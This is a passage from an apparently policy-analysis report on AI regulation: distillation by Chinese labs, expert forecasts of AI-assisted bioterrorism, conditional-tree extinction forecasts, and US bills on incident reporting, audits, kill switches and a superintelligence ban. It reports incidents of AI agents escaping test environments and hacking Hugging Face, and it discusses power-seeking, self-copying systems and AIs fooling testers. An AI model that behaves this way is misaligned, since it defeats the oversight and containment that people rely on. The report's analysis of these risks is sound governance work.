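The evidence on distillation is patchy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Training on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made some smaller models much better at mathematics, but the gains were smaller on a test of scientific knowledge. Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

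The public accusations leave it unclear how much distillation matters. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and obtaining embargoed Nvidia chips, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). Beijing replied that American companies had copied Chinese models. thezvi judges that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3 but explains nowhere near all of its abilities. Kimi K3 was also very large, and its overall score was on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

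A better test is what happens when Chinese developers lose access to American models. GLM-5.3 is some evidence against the reply, because within about five months it matched the kind of ability that Anthropic had kept from the public. This evidence is inconclusive, since Z.ai could have learned from other strong American models in the meantime.

In the autumn of 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months. Raschka's December figure of 93 days shows no such widening yet, but the models released by then may have finished most of their training before the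 changes.

If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether reduced access to chips or to distillation caused it, because both were restricted at about the same time. The distinction matters because a slowdown in American research would leave China with less to copy but wouldn't take away its chips. The most useful evidence would be how quickly Chinese models acquired abilities that every American company withheld. If they acquired those as quickly as other abilities, the reply would be much weaker.

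American law can reach Chinese developers indirectly through chips. The Institute for Progress forecasts that American-designed chips will provide about 65 percent of China's AI computing power in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Export rules can therefore slow Chinese developers but can't make them test a model or protect its weights.

### China's own rules and the talks with Washington

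The offset also depends on how China regulates its companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The rules focus heavily on political content and exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A framework that Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding. Whatever checks Z.ai had to pass did not stop it from releasing GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards. The release suggests that China's rules may not do enough to prevent misuse, but it is weak evidence of how carefully Chinese laboratories would handle a system that might escape their control.

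A common rule for the United States and China would remove most of the objection. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account called for keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither account mentions a limit on development or a way to inspect each other's laboratories. For now, the talks justify giving some probability to a later common rule, but not assuming one in the baseline.

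### What Europe can reach

The EU's power comes from its market. The AI Act applies to any developer that sells there, including Chinese ones. But American companies do most of their training and internal research in the United States, where European officials can't enter a building or switch off a computer.

European rules can still change what companies do outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), explains that companies often follow EU standards worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate European product would cost too much. This should work fairly well for testing and security. A company trains a model once, so testing it for Europe or protecting its weights from theft also benefits customers elsewhere. The effect should be weaker for filters on a model's answers, because a company can easily switch them on in one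 country and off in another.

A company can also avoid European rules by leaving the European market. Suppose it earns $4 billion of its $20 billion yearly revenue in Europe. It would pay $50 million for tests to keep those sales, but it might give them up if complying meant delaying every model worldwide by a year.

Developers have responded to European regulation both by changing their products and by withholding them. When Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there, then restored it about four weeks later with changes to privacy and age checks. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next model that could handle images from the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable.

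If a developer withdrew its model from Europe, the Commission would lose most of its influence over the model, and Europeans would still be exposed to the largest harms. An epidemic that began with the model's help in another country could spread to Europe, and an AI system that had escaped its developer's control could attack European computers from anywhere. Europe therefore has the most influence over duties that cost developers little compared with what the European market is worth to them, and the least over limits on the speed of development.

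### How reach differs by pathway

Someone who can't get help from Claude can easily try GLM-5.3 instead, so a rule on closed models mainly delays misuse. Rules aimed at other steps of an attack don't have this weakness, because measures such as screening DNA orders and repairing hospital software help whichever model the attacker uses.

The risk of losing control of a model inside the most advanced laboratories is harder to move abroad. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and a company can't quickly rebuild a data center like Colossus 2 in another country. If Congress chose to regulate how companies use their models internally, American law could therefore cover nearly all of the danger from the first system capable of taking over, while European law would cover much less of it.

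A Chinese laboratory might match the first highly capable American system some months later, and an American rule would not bind that laboratory. How much the rule reduces risk over ten years therefore depends on whether the first system, or governments that anticipated it, could make later systems less dangerous. Safety methods can spread by the same routes as capabilities, so an American company that found a reliable way to control its models could lower the risk in China by publishing it.

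## Expert forecasts of how far safeguards would lower the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate how much safeguards would lower the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism. Such numbers have to come from people's estimates because no government can test safeguards by imposing them on a random half of the world and comparing the number of epidemics with the other half.

### The biosecurity forecast

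The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI and for some scenarios with safeguards in place.

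| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are closed weights for frontier models, protection against jailbreaks, and DNA screening in major economies. AI's help with influenza adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 89 percent of the increase. The reduction is 68 percent of the total 1.25 percent risk, and this is the figure to compare with effectiveness in the formula for risk reduction, because the formula applies to a pathway's total risk.

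Even the 68 percent figure reflects more than how well the safeguards work. The scenario assumes that frontier models really are closed and protected, so it takes much of the safeguards' reach and compliance for granted. The experts may also have allowed for attackers who buy DNA from a seller in a country without screening. If so, lowering the figure again for limited reach would count that problem twice. Because these are conditional probabilities, some experts may have imagined governments acting only after a scare, which would make the safeguards look less effective than they are.

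The forecast is higher in the second row, where AI does well on a test, than in the third, where half of all non-experts can make influenza. This is odd, because the third scenario sounds more dangerous. The experts may have taken the test score as a sign that AI could also help trained virologists, or the difference may be noise. It is only a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

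### AI rules or DNA screening?

The institute's summary gives only the combined effect of the safeguards, so the 89 percent can't be credited to AI regulation alone. The AI safeguards also combine two measures, a ban on open-weight frontier models and protection against jailbreaks.

Suppose that each half stops a fixed share of the added risk, independently of the other. The 89 percent is then compatible with very different divisions, such as these invented ones:

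| Share removed by AI rules alone | Share removed by DNA screening alone | What AI rules add once screening is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82% | 7 points |
| 68% | 68% | 22 points |
| 80% | 47% | 42 points |

In the middle row, the two halves are equally effective, but whichever comes second adds only 22 points because the first has already stopped most of the attacks.

The scenario also assumes that AI rules would reach all misuse risk, which American and European law can't achieve because attackers can switch to Chinese open-weight models. A rule on closed models might reach only about 31 percent of that risk, as in the earlier illustration. AI rules in the middle row would then remove 21 percent of the added risk instead of 68 percent. The whole package would still remove 74 percent, since screening also applies to attackers who use open models, but AI rules would add only about 7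 points to what screening would remove alone.

There are reasons outside the forecast to expect a lot from screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the Institute for Progress, says that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and that a small number of companies supply the complex orders. It estimates that the risk would fall meaningfully only if roughly 80 percent of commercial providers screened their orders. Screening can work without full coverage if would-be attackers don't know which providers screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for screening to be required by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

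The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. AI agents are already good at disguising DNA orders, so limits on AI might make screening work better, and each measure would then lower risk more with the other in place. But screening would also stop some attacks that don't involve AI, so part of the 0.85-point fall may be risk that AI never added.

### How well the forecasters have done

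OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists within about two months of the survey's end, though most participants had expected AI to take until after 2030. AI had probably also reached a second threshold, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

TIME reported in a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, because the experts had linked that test result to a risk of 1.5 percent instead of 0.3. But the experts made that forecast in advance, and might not have raised their estimates as much once the result came in. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts no earlier than August 2025, at least four months after o3's result. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, although the question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were not necessarily the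 same people, some may not have known about the test, and companies had added safeguards in the meantime. Even so, there was no sign of a fivefold jump. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a fairer check.

The second group made the opposite mistake about Active Site's laboratory trial, expecting far more novices to succeed with AI than actually did. Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8 percent success without language models and 16 percent with them. But they too expected AI to double the success rate, and it made no detectable difference. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters of the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck.

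Learning the results changed estimates of epidemic risk only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change is reasonable for people who think most of the risk comes from trained biologists or laboratory accidents, which the trial did not test. This also means that laboratory trials of novices can't settle much of the disagreement about the risk.

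Forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. Their median estimate was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, and 1.3 percent if half succeeded with AI. The earlier group had given almost the same figure, 1.25 percent, for a world where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the tasks differ and both groups could share mistaken assumptions.

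Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to answer difficult questions, but they also expected novices to be able to use the answers sooner than they could. These errors don't cancel out, because the forecast about safeguards depends on what novices can do. It assumes that half of non-experts can make influenza, and mid-2025 models were nowhere near enabling that. If AI currently adds only 0.1 points to the yearly risk, safeguards that remove 89 percent of the increase would lower the risk by 0.09 points, not 0.85. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7 percent of novices to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. A law designed around those figures could come too late, since the first group of forecasters badly misjudged the pace of progress.

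### Conditional trees

Most of the disagreement over AI is about whether AI systems could escape control and kill everyone, and forecasts about a single pathway leave this out. A conditional tree can show which events would change people's minds about such a distant outcome. Its first branches are events that may or may not happen in the next few years or decades, and each path ends in a revised probability of the outcome.

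McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, applied the method to the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. From May 2022 to October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. In interviews of about an hour each, they asked for events that would change the person's estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with definite criteria, and eight superforecasters rated them all, spending about a minute on each. The most promising questions then went into a survey in which superforecasters were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each.

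The rating measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about extinction risk from the answer to a question. It depends on both how likely the event is and how far it would move the forecaster's estimate of that risk, so a question about an event that would greatly change the estimate but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. A score of 100 percent would mean that the answer removed all uncertainty about extinction. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1 percent, and would raise it to 5 percent after an event with a one in ten chance of happening, the question scores about 9 percent.

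The superforecasters' top-rated question was whether AI systems will cause more than a million unintended deaths by 2050 and a panel of experts will then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger of a repeat. On average, they gave this a 6 percent chance, said it would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 23, and gave the question a score of 6.3 percent.

The average of 23 is a poor guide to what a typical superforecaster would think after such a disaster, because only seven people answered and one strong opinion dominated the result. If six people would double their estimate and one would multiply it by 150, the average would also be about 23. No single person could consistently hold both average views, that the disaster has a 6 percent chance of happening and that it would multiply the risk by 23. An event with a 6 percent chance can't multiply a risk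 by more than about 17, or the risk from that event alone would exceed the total.

The same thing happened with the top question for 2030, whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. One forecaster scored it at 25 percent. Without that score, the average would fall from about 3.6 percent to about 0.5 percent.

The result for a less dramatic question was more stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers. The question was whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable an AI system that cost more than $5 million because it sought power, for example by hacking or copying itself. The superforecasters gave this a 38 percent chance and said that such a shutdown would multiply their risk estimate by 2.4. The 2026 incidents at AISI and OpenAI came close to meeting this condition, but ending a test or pausing training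 probably doesn't count as disabling a system.

### Why a question about regulation scored low

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated popular questions from forecasting websites. One of these, about restrictions on computing power, scored 0.13 percent, about a fiftieth of the score for the question about a million deaths. This low score doesn't necessarily mean that they think such restrictions are useless.

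The score doesn't show that, because a question also scores low if forecasters already feel sure of the answer, however much the policy matters. A policy's adoption can also be evidence of greater danger, which can mask the policy's good effects. Suppose a forecaster thinks that strict limits on computing power would halve the risk, but that governments would adopt them only in a world that was already twice as dangerous. News of the limits would not change the forecaster's estimate, so the question would score zero.

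The top-rated question has a related problem because it combines two events, a million deaths and a failed government response. A high rating could mean that the deaths, the failed response, or both would alarm forecasters. To estimate how much a good response would help, forecasters would need to answer a second question in which effective new rules follow the same million deaths. The difference between the two answers would be a rough estimate of what governments could still achieve after a disaster, though a government that responds well may be better at other things too.

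The worried experts took a separate survey, in which four to six of them answered each question. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 17 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the superforecasters. One of their highest-rated questions described a world in 2070 with heavy spending on AI, expert agreement that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety. The experts said these conditions would multiply their risk estimate by 4.2, while the superforecasters said 1.3. The experts may expect politics to matter more, but the difficulty of alignment could explain the whole difference.

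McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the ratings. Most studies of forecasting accuracy cover questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how accurate people are about conditional questions that run to 2050. Forecasters often first gave logically inconsistent answers and had to revise them. When seven of the superforecasters returned in 2024 to rate combinations of events, their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94 percent, nearly four times the earlier figure, because two of them had changed their minds.

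### Surveys about particular measures

Lawmakers usually have to choose among specific duties. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk named in the EU's AI Act. The risks were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. For each measure, the experts rated how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each risk.

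| Measure | Share of experts who agreed, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of the company's testing methods | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Risk limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

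These percentages show how many experts think a measure would help, but not how much they think it would lower the risk. Even if 91 percent of experts think that incident reporting would help, it might help only slightly. A measure that divided experts, such as a halt at a fixed limit, could have a larger expected effect if its supporters thought it would prevent most disasters. The survey also has no category for loss of control, so it provides little guidance on the danger that most worries many supporters of stricter rules.

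The survey told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. This sets compliance at 1 in the formula. Several respondents objected that these assumptions were big "ifs".

Existing laws also differ from the measures the experts rated. Incident reporting in the survey included near misses, and several experts considered this important and compared it with reporting in aviation. Under the American state laws, most incidents count only once someone has been hurt. Nearly two thirds of respondents put an audit of the model's safety before release among their ten preferred measures, whereas Illinois will require a yearly check on compliance. The high ratings therefore don't apply to existing laws, but they suggest specific amendments.

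The sample probably leaned towards regulation. A quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and people working in industry made up 17 percent of those invited but 8 percent of those who completed it. More respondents from industry might have given lower ratings or pointed out practical problems that academics missed. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

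A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. They thought that practical measures and sensible regulation would reduce the worst risks, but that several would still have at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

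Those numbers are surprisingly high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the period would be 85 percent. The biosecurity experts' 0.3 percent a year adds up to only 1.5 percent over five years. Part of the gap comes from the Delphi study's broader definition of catastrophe, which includes financial losses of more than $100 billion. Fraud and cyberattacks could cause such losses without killing anyone. The 24 risks probably also overlap, and people who consider dangers one at a time tend to overestimate each. The study's claim that regulation would help is more believable than its risk estimates, but the study doesn't specify which regulation would help or by how much.

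The makeup of the panel also matters. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study on European AI policy, 18 percent of respondents expected extreme risks from AI within two decades, and several worried more about nearer social harms than about threats to human existence. Such a panel would probably choose different rules from a panel of people who study loss of control.

### What forecasts add to experiments

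Forecasts can include factors that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as whether police would stop an attacker, and they can cover laws that no country has passed. Predicting the effects of future regulation requires some judgement of this kind, and a forecast at least makes it explicit.

Nobody can check the final number. At a risk of 0.3 percent a year, the average wait for one such epidemic is more than 300 years, so decades without one would hardly distinguish that estimate from 0.1 percent. Even forecasts of more frequent events can be hard to score. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti mentions a 2005 survey by the office of Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts estimated a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2007, so scoring that forecast depends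 on whether those bombings count as such an attack.

Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. If a law cut the risk by two thirds, it would remove about 0.003 percentage points a year at the low end of that range and 0.67 at the high end. The answers converged after participants saw the trial results and each other's forecasts, but they could have converged on a wrong answer.

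Forecasters may agree more about how much safeguards would reduce the risk than about how large the risk is, since someone who thinks bioterrorism is very unlikely can still accept that screening would stop most of it. That would make the 68 percent reduction more useful than the 0.3 percent baseline. But no evidence yet shows that forecasters are better at judging the reduction than the baseline.

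Some of the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* already assume future laws. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to require protections before the death toll got that high. Others may not have, so the average of all the estimates is a baseline that doesn't correspond to any particular set of laws.

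It would help to ask forecasters about steps that can be checked within a year or two, such as how many disguised test orders for dangerous DNA get past sellers before and after a screening law takes effect. Comparing their answers with the results would show whose judgement about safeguards deserves more weight, though it would not give the risk of an epidemic.

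## The smallest tightening that could change the risk

To find a minimal tightening, one can choose a harm pathway, list its steps, look for one that the baseline leaves open, and identify the smallest legal change that would close it.

It can be unclear which of two laws is the smaller tightening, because one may cost companies more while the other gives officials more power. A practical test is to remove a proposal's clauses one at a time. If the risk would still fall by the stated amount without a clause, that clause isn't part of the minimum. Two very different laws can both contain only necessary clauses, and the choice between them then depends on whether one objects more to the cost or to the officials' power.

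**Biological weapons.** Suppose the aim is to lower the ten-year risk in the earlier invented example from 1.0 percent to 0.8 percent. An attacker needs both advice and materials. A rule on closed models leaves the advice available from open-weight models, so with a reach of 0.31, compliance of 0.8 and effectiveness of 0.5, it would remove only 0.12 percentage points. A duty to screen DNA orders also covers attackers who use open models. If its reach were 0.8 and the other figures were the same, it would remove 0.32 points. On these numbers, the smallest tightening that meets the aim is the screening duty rather than a rule about AI models.

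**Cyberattacks.** The open step is the time between a model's discovery of a flaw and the day potential victims install the fix. Developers can already choose to give defenders early access to a model. A law could require this head start for models above a set level of cyber capability, since attackers might otherwise get the model as soon as defenders do. It would also need to give hospitals, power companies and similar operators a deadline for installing urgent fixes, because each published fix would show attackers where to look, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

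**Loss of control.** The gap is in testing and internal use, where American law requires plans and summaries but no specific containment measures. The smallest change would be a duty to contain and monitor AI agents at those stages. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such a duty might be enough for today's agents but not for a system that could defeat its containment. The minimum for that system would probably include a power to halt its use.

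### Wider incident reporting

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would close the main gap in the state reporting rules. It would count the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and give the developer 72 hours to report it. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent that left its test environment for an hour doesn't count.

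Reporting prevents little by itself, so its value in the calculation comes mostly from making later rules better or more likely. Enforcing it takes few resources, but someone has to be able to investigate. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review every developer's report and could demand more detail than California does.

The duty could also discourage monitoring. It begins when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, so a company that watches its agents closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. If reports bring fines and bad publicity, some companies may watch less closely. Lawmakers could prevent this by also requiring monitoring, or by protecting companies that promptly report near misses.

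Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's November redraft would also require companies to disclose how far their AI develops its own successors without people, a process called recursive self-improvement, and to have this audited. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a similar disclosure rule in October. Officials would then know how much of the research AI was doing, which greatly affects how much time they have to act.

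### Outside audits

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan, much as in Illinois. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a government-licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The assessor would report at least every six months and cover internal use.

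The yearly audit mainly raises compliance. The assessment could raise effectiveness, because the assessor recommends corrections. The bill doesn't expressly require the company to make them, but the company has to describe what it will do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough.

The standard for "adequate" is also looser than it sounds, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $2 trillion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster. The expected harm would be $1 trillion, so the model would pass.

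It is also unclear whether anyone could do the assessments well. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposal rely on methods that don't exist yet, and the FRONTIER Act's assessors would have the same difficulty. The assessments would also start late, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable one got its licence. If licensing took three months, companies could wait until 21 months after the bill became law to hire one.

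Assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct. This removes one reason to be careful, although few firms would take the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them. The main sanction is loss of licence, which an assessor would face if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. Anthropic's draft bill would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, CNA reports.

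### Powers to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. This could make a response to loss of control more effective, but only once someone notices the problem, which took AISI three days in July. Regulators would need to hold drills, since a company could otherwise discover in an emergency that its switch didn't work. The switch wouldn't stop copies running on other people's computers. Hackers could also target it to disable a service that hospitals relied on.

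The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to some models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, to test for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so with too few testers the law might do little except add delay. The review would also come too late if a model escaped while its developer was still using it internally.

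Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if they found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use against loss of control. Suppose tests suggested that a model had a 2 percent chance each month of escaping and causing mass harm. A judge might well find that the harm wasn't imminent, although the risk would add up to 22 percent over a year. Commerce would need evidence strong enough for a court, and that evidence might exist only after the model had escaped.

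The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" more broadly. Its definition includes any catastrophic risk that is already present, so a model that poses a foreseeable and material risk today might qualify even if the harm were years away. A court could read the definition more narrowly. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a qualifying model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and then for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding. Courts generally could not intervene until the second stage. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

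An official could abuse this power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. As protection, the bill requires the Secretary to give reasons, justify the order at a hearing if the company asks for one, and tell Congress within three days. It is uncertain whether these requirements would restrain a determined administration.

Both bills would also take powers away. Anthropic's draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one in June would be unenforceable if a court decided that such a risk was the real reason for it, though officials might avoid this by citing some other danger to national security. The new power lowers risk only to the extent that it works better than the improvised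 ones it replaces.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The four options in *How to pace the US frontier* would limit development even if nobody had found a fault in a particular model. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would enforce them.

| Option | The limit | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power in use goes to outside customers | Generate training data beforehand and save it for later |
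| Computing shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Get training data from a customer that uses its models |
| Older models | Only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Disguise research as some other use |
| Risk limit | For example, a 1% chance of AI takeover per month from each company | Press the assessors for a low estimate |

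The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap, followed by either the computing shares or the older-models rule, and eventually by the risk limit. All four measures would mainly make the law more effective against loss of control, and would do much less about misuse of models that are already available.

The computing shares would leave 5 percent for research into stronger models, a tenth of what Gan assumes for a racing company. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to build stronger models would then pay for all the research but share the benefit with its rivals. Strict publication rules might also keep companies from running safety experiments on their real systems, because publishing the work would reveal valuable secrets, including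 to Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent and raising it if the results are good.

The older-models rule is a much longer version of Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days. The more AI was speeding up research, the more the rule would slow it. People who doubt that AI will soon transform AI research could therefore accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow research hardly at all. The public would also probably get each model before that model helped to build its successor.

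A risk limit is the most precisely targeted option, because it rewards a company for choosing a safer design and not just for waiting. It is also the hardest to enforce, because it depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. The government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit on computing power that applied equally to everyone. A 1 percent risk each month is also very high. The AI Futures Project compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Spread over every hour of the month, the AI limit is about 14,000 times as high, and an AI catastrophe would do far more harm than a plane crash.

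The project's members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now or wait until AI has fully automated coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They all support trying a moderate version immediately, such as a required safety share of 5 to 20 percent. That trial is the smallest tightening they propose. It would reduce risk directly if the safety research was useful, and it would show whether auditors can check how a company uses its chips.

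### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strongest proposal in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently bar companies from developing or deploying AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. WLRN quotes this wording from a summary of the bill.

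A ban that everyone obeyed would remove nearly all the risk from systems of that kind, but the definition is hard to apply. Today's models already outperform most people at many tasks, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether "match or exceed" refers to some, most or all tasks. A company also can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. To work, the ban would need a limit that inspectors could check in advance, such as a cap on computing power, and the limit would have to fall as training methods improved.

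A permanent American ban also has the largest possible offset. It would eventually give the lead to any country that didn't adopt one, unless the others agreed to stop too. If the ban later collapsed, companies might by then have accumulated enough chips for a very fast takeoff. Supporters can reply that a permanent loss of control would be worse than losing a lead, and that Washington can't credibly ask Beijing for a ban it won't adopt itself.

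### Do weak rules matter?

Some people who fear extinction from AI think reporting rules and audits barely change the risk. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool its testers, that companies will drop their safety plans when the plans become inconvenient, and that campaigning for a weak law takes time away from campaigning for a strong one. Many of them support weak laws anyway, because disclosure might reveal frightening behaviour while governments can still respond.

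Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, value the same rules more highly. They want governments to avoid strict regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expert staff, information and flexible legal powers. They argue that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows which dangers it will bring, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that competent institutions take years to build. They oppose strict rules today because governments have been bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer soon made a 1992 American law on home audio recording mostly obsolete.

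An invented example shows how preparation could be valuable even if it prevented nothing directly. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the government will eventually decide to act forcefully. Its response would lower the ten-year risk by 0.2 percentage points without trained staff and by 0.5 with them. Preparation is then worth 0.12 points (0.4 × 0.3). If the danger arrived before the new office was working in half of the cases where the government acts, that value would fall to 0.06 points. So the dispute is largely about how much time is left. Someone who expects a dangerous takeoff within two years should put little weight on an office that will take three years to start working.

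Winter and Bullock also warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. They use this as an argument against strict rules, but it also applies to weak ones. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If a cheap model below the thresholds became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Weak rules might also create false reassurance if lawmakers consider the problem solved or the public mistakes an audited company for a safe one. Or they might make stronger rules easier to pass, since people who agree to a small request are sometimes readier to agree to a larger one (the foot-in-the-door effect). A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of 15 years of experiments found that this effect was inconsistent and sometimes reversed. The experiments tested individuals, not legislatures, so they can't settle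 the question. The design of the rule probably matters, because a certificate of safety invites complacency in a way that a public list of escapes and thefts doesn't.

### Large companies and state laws

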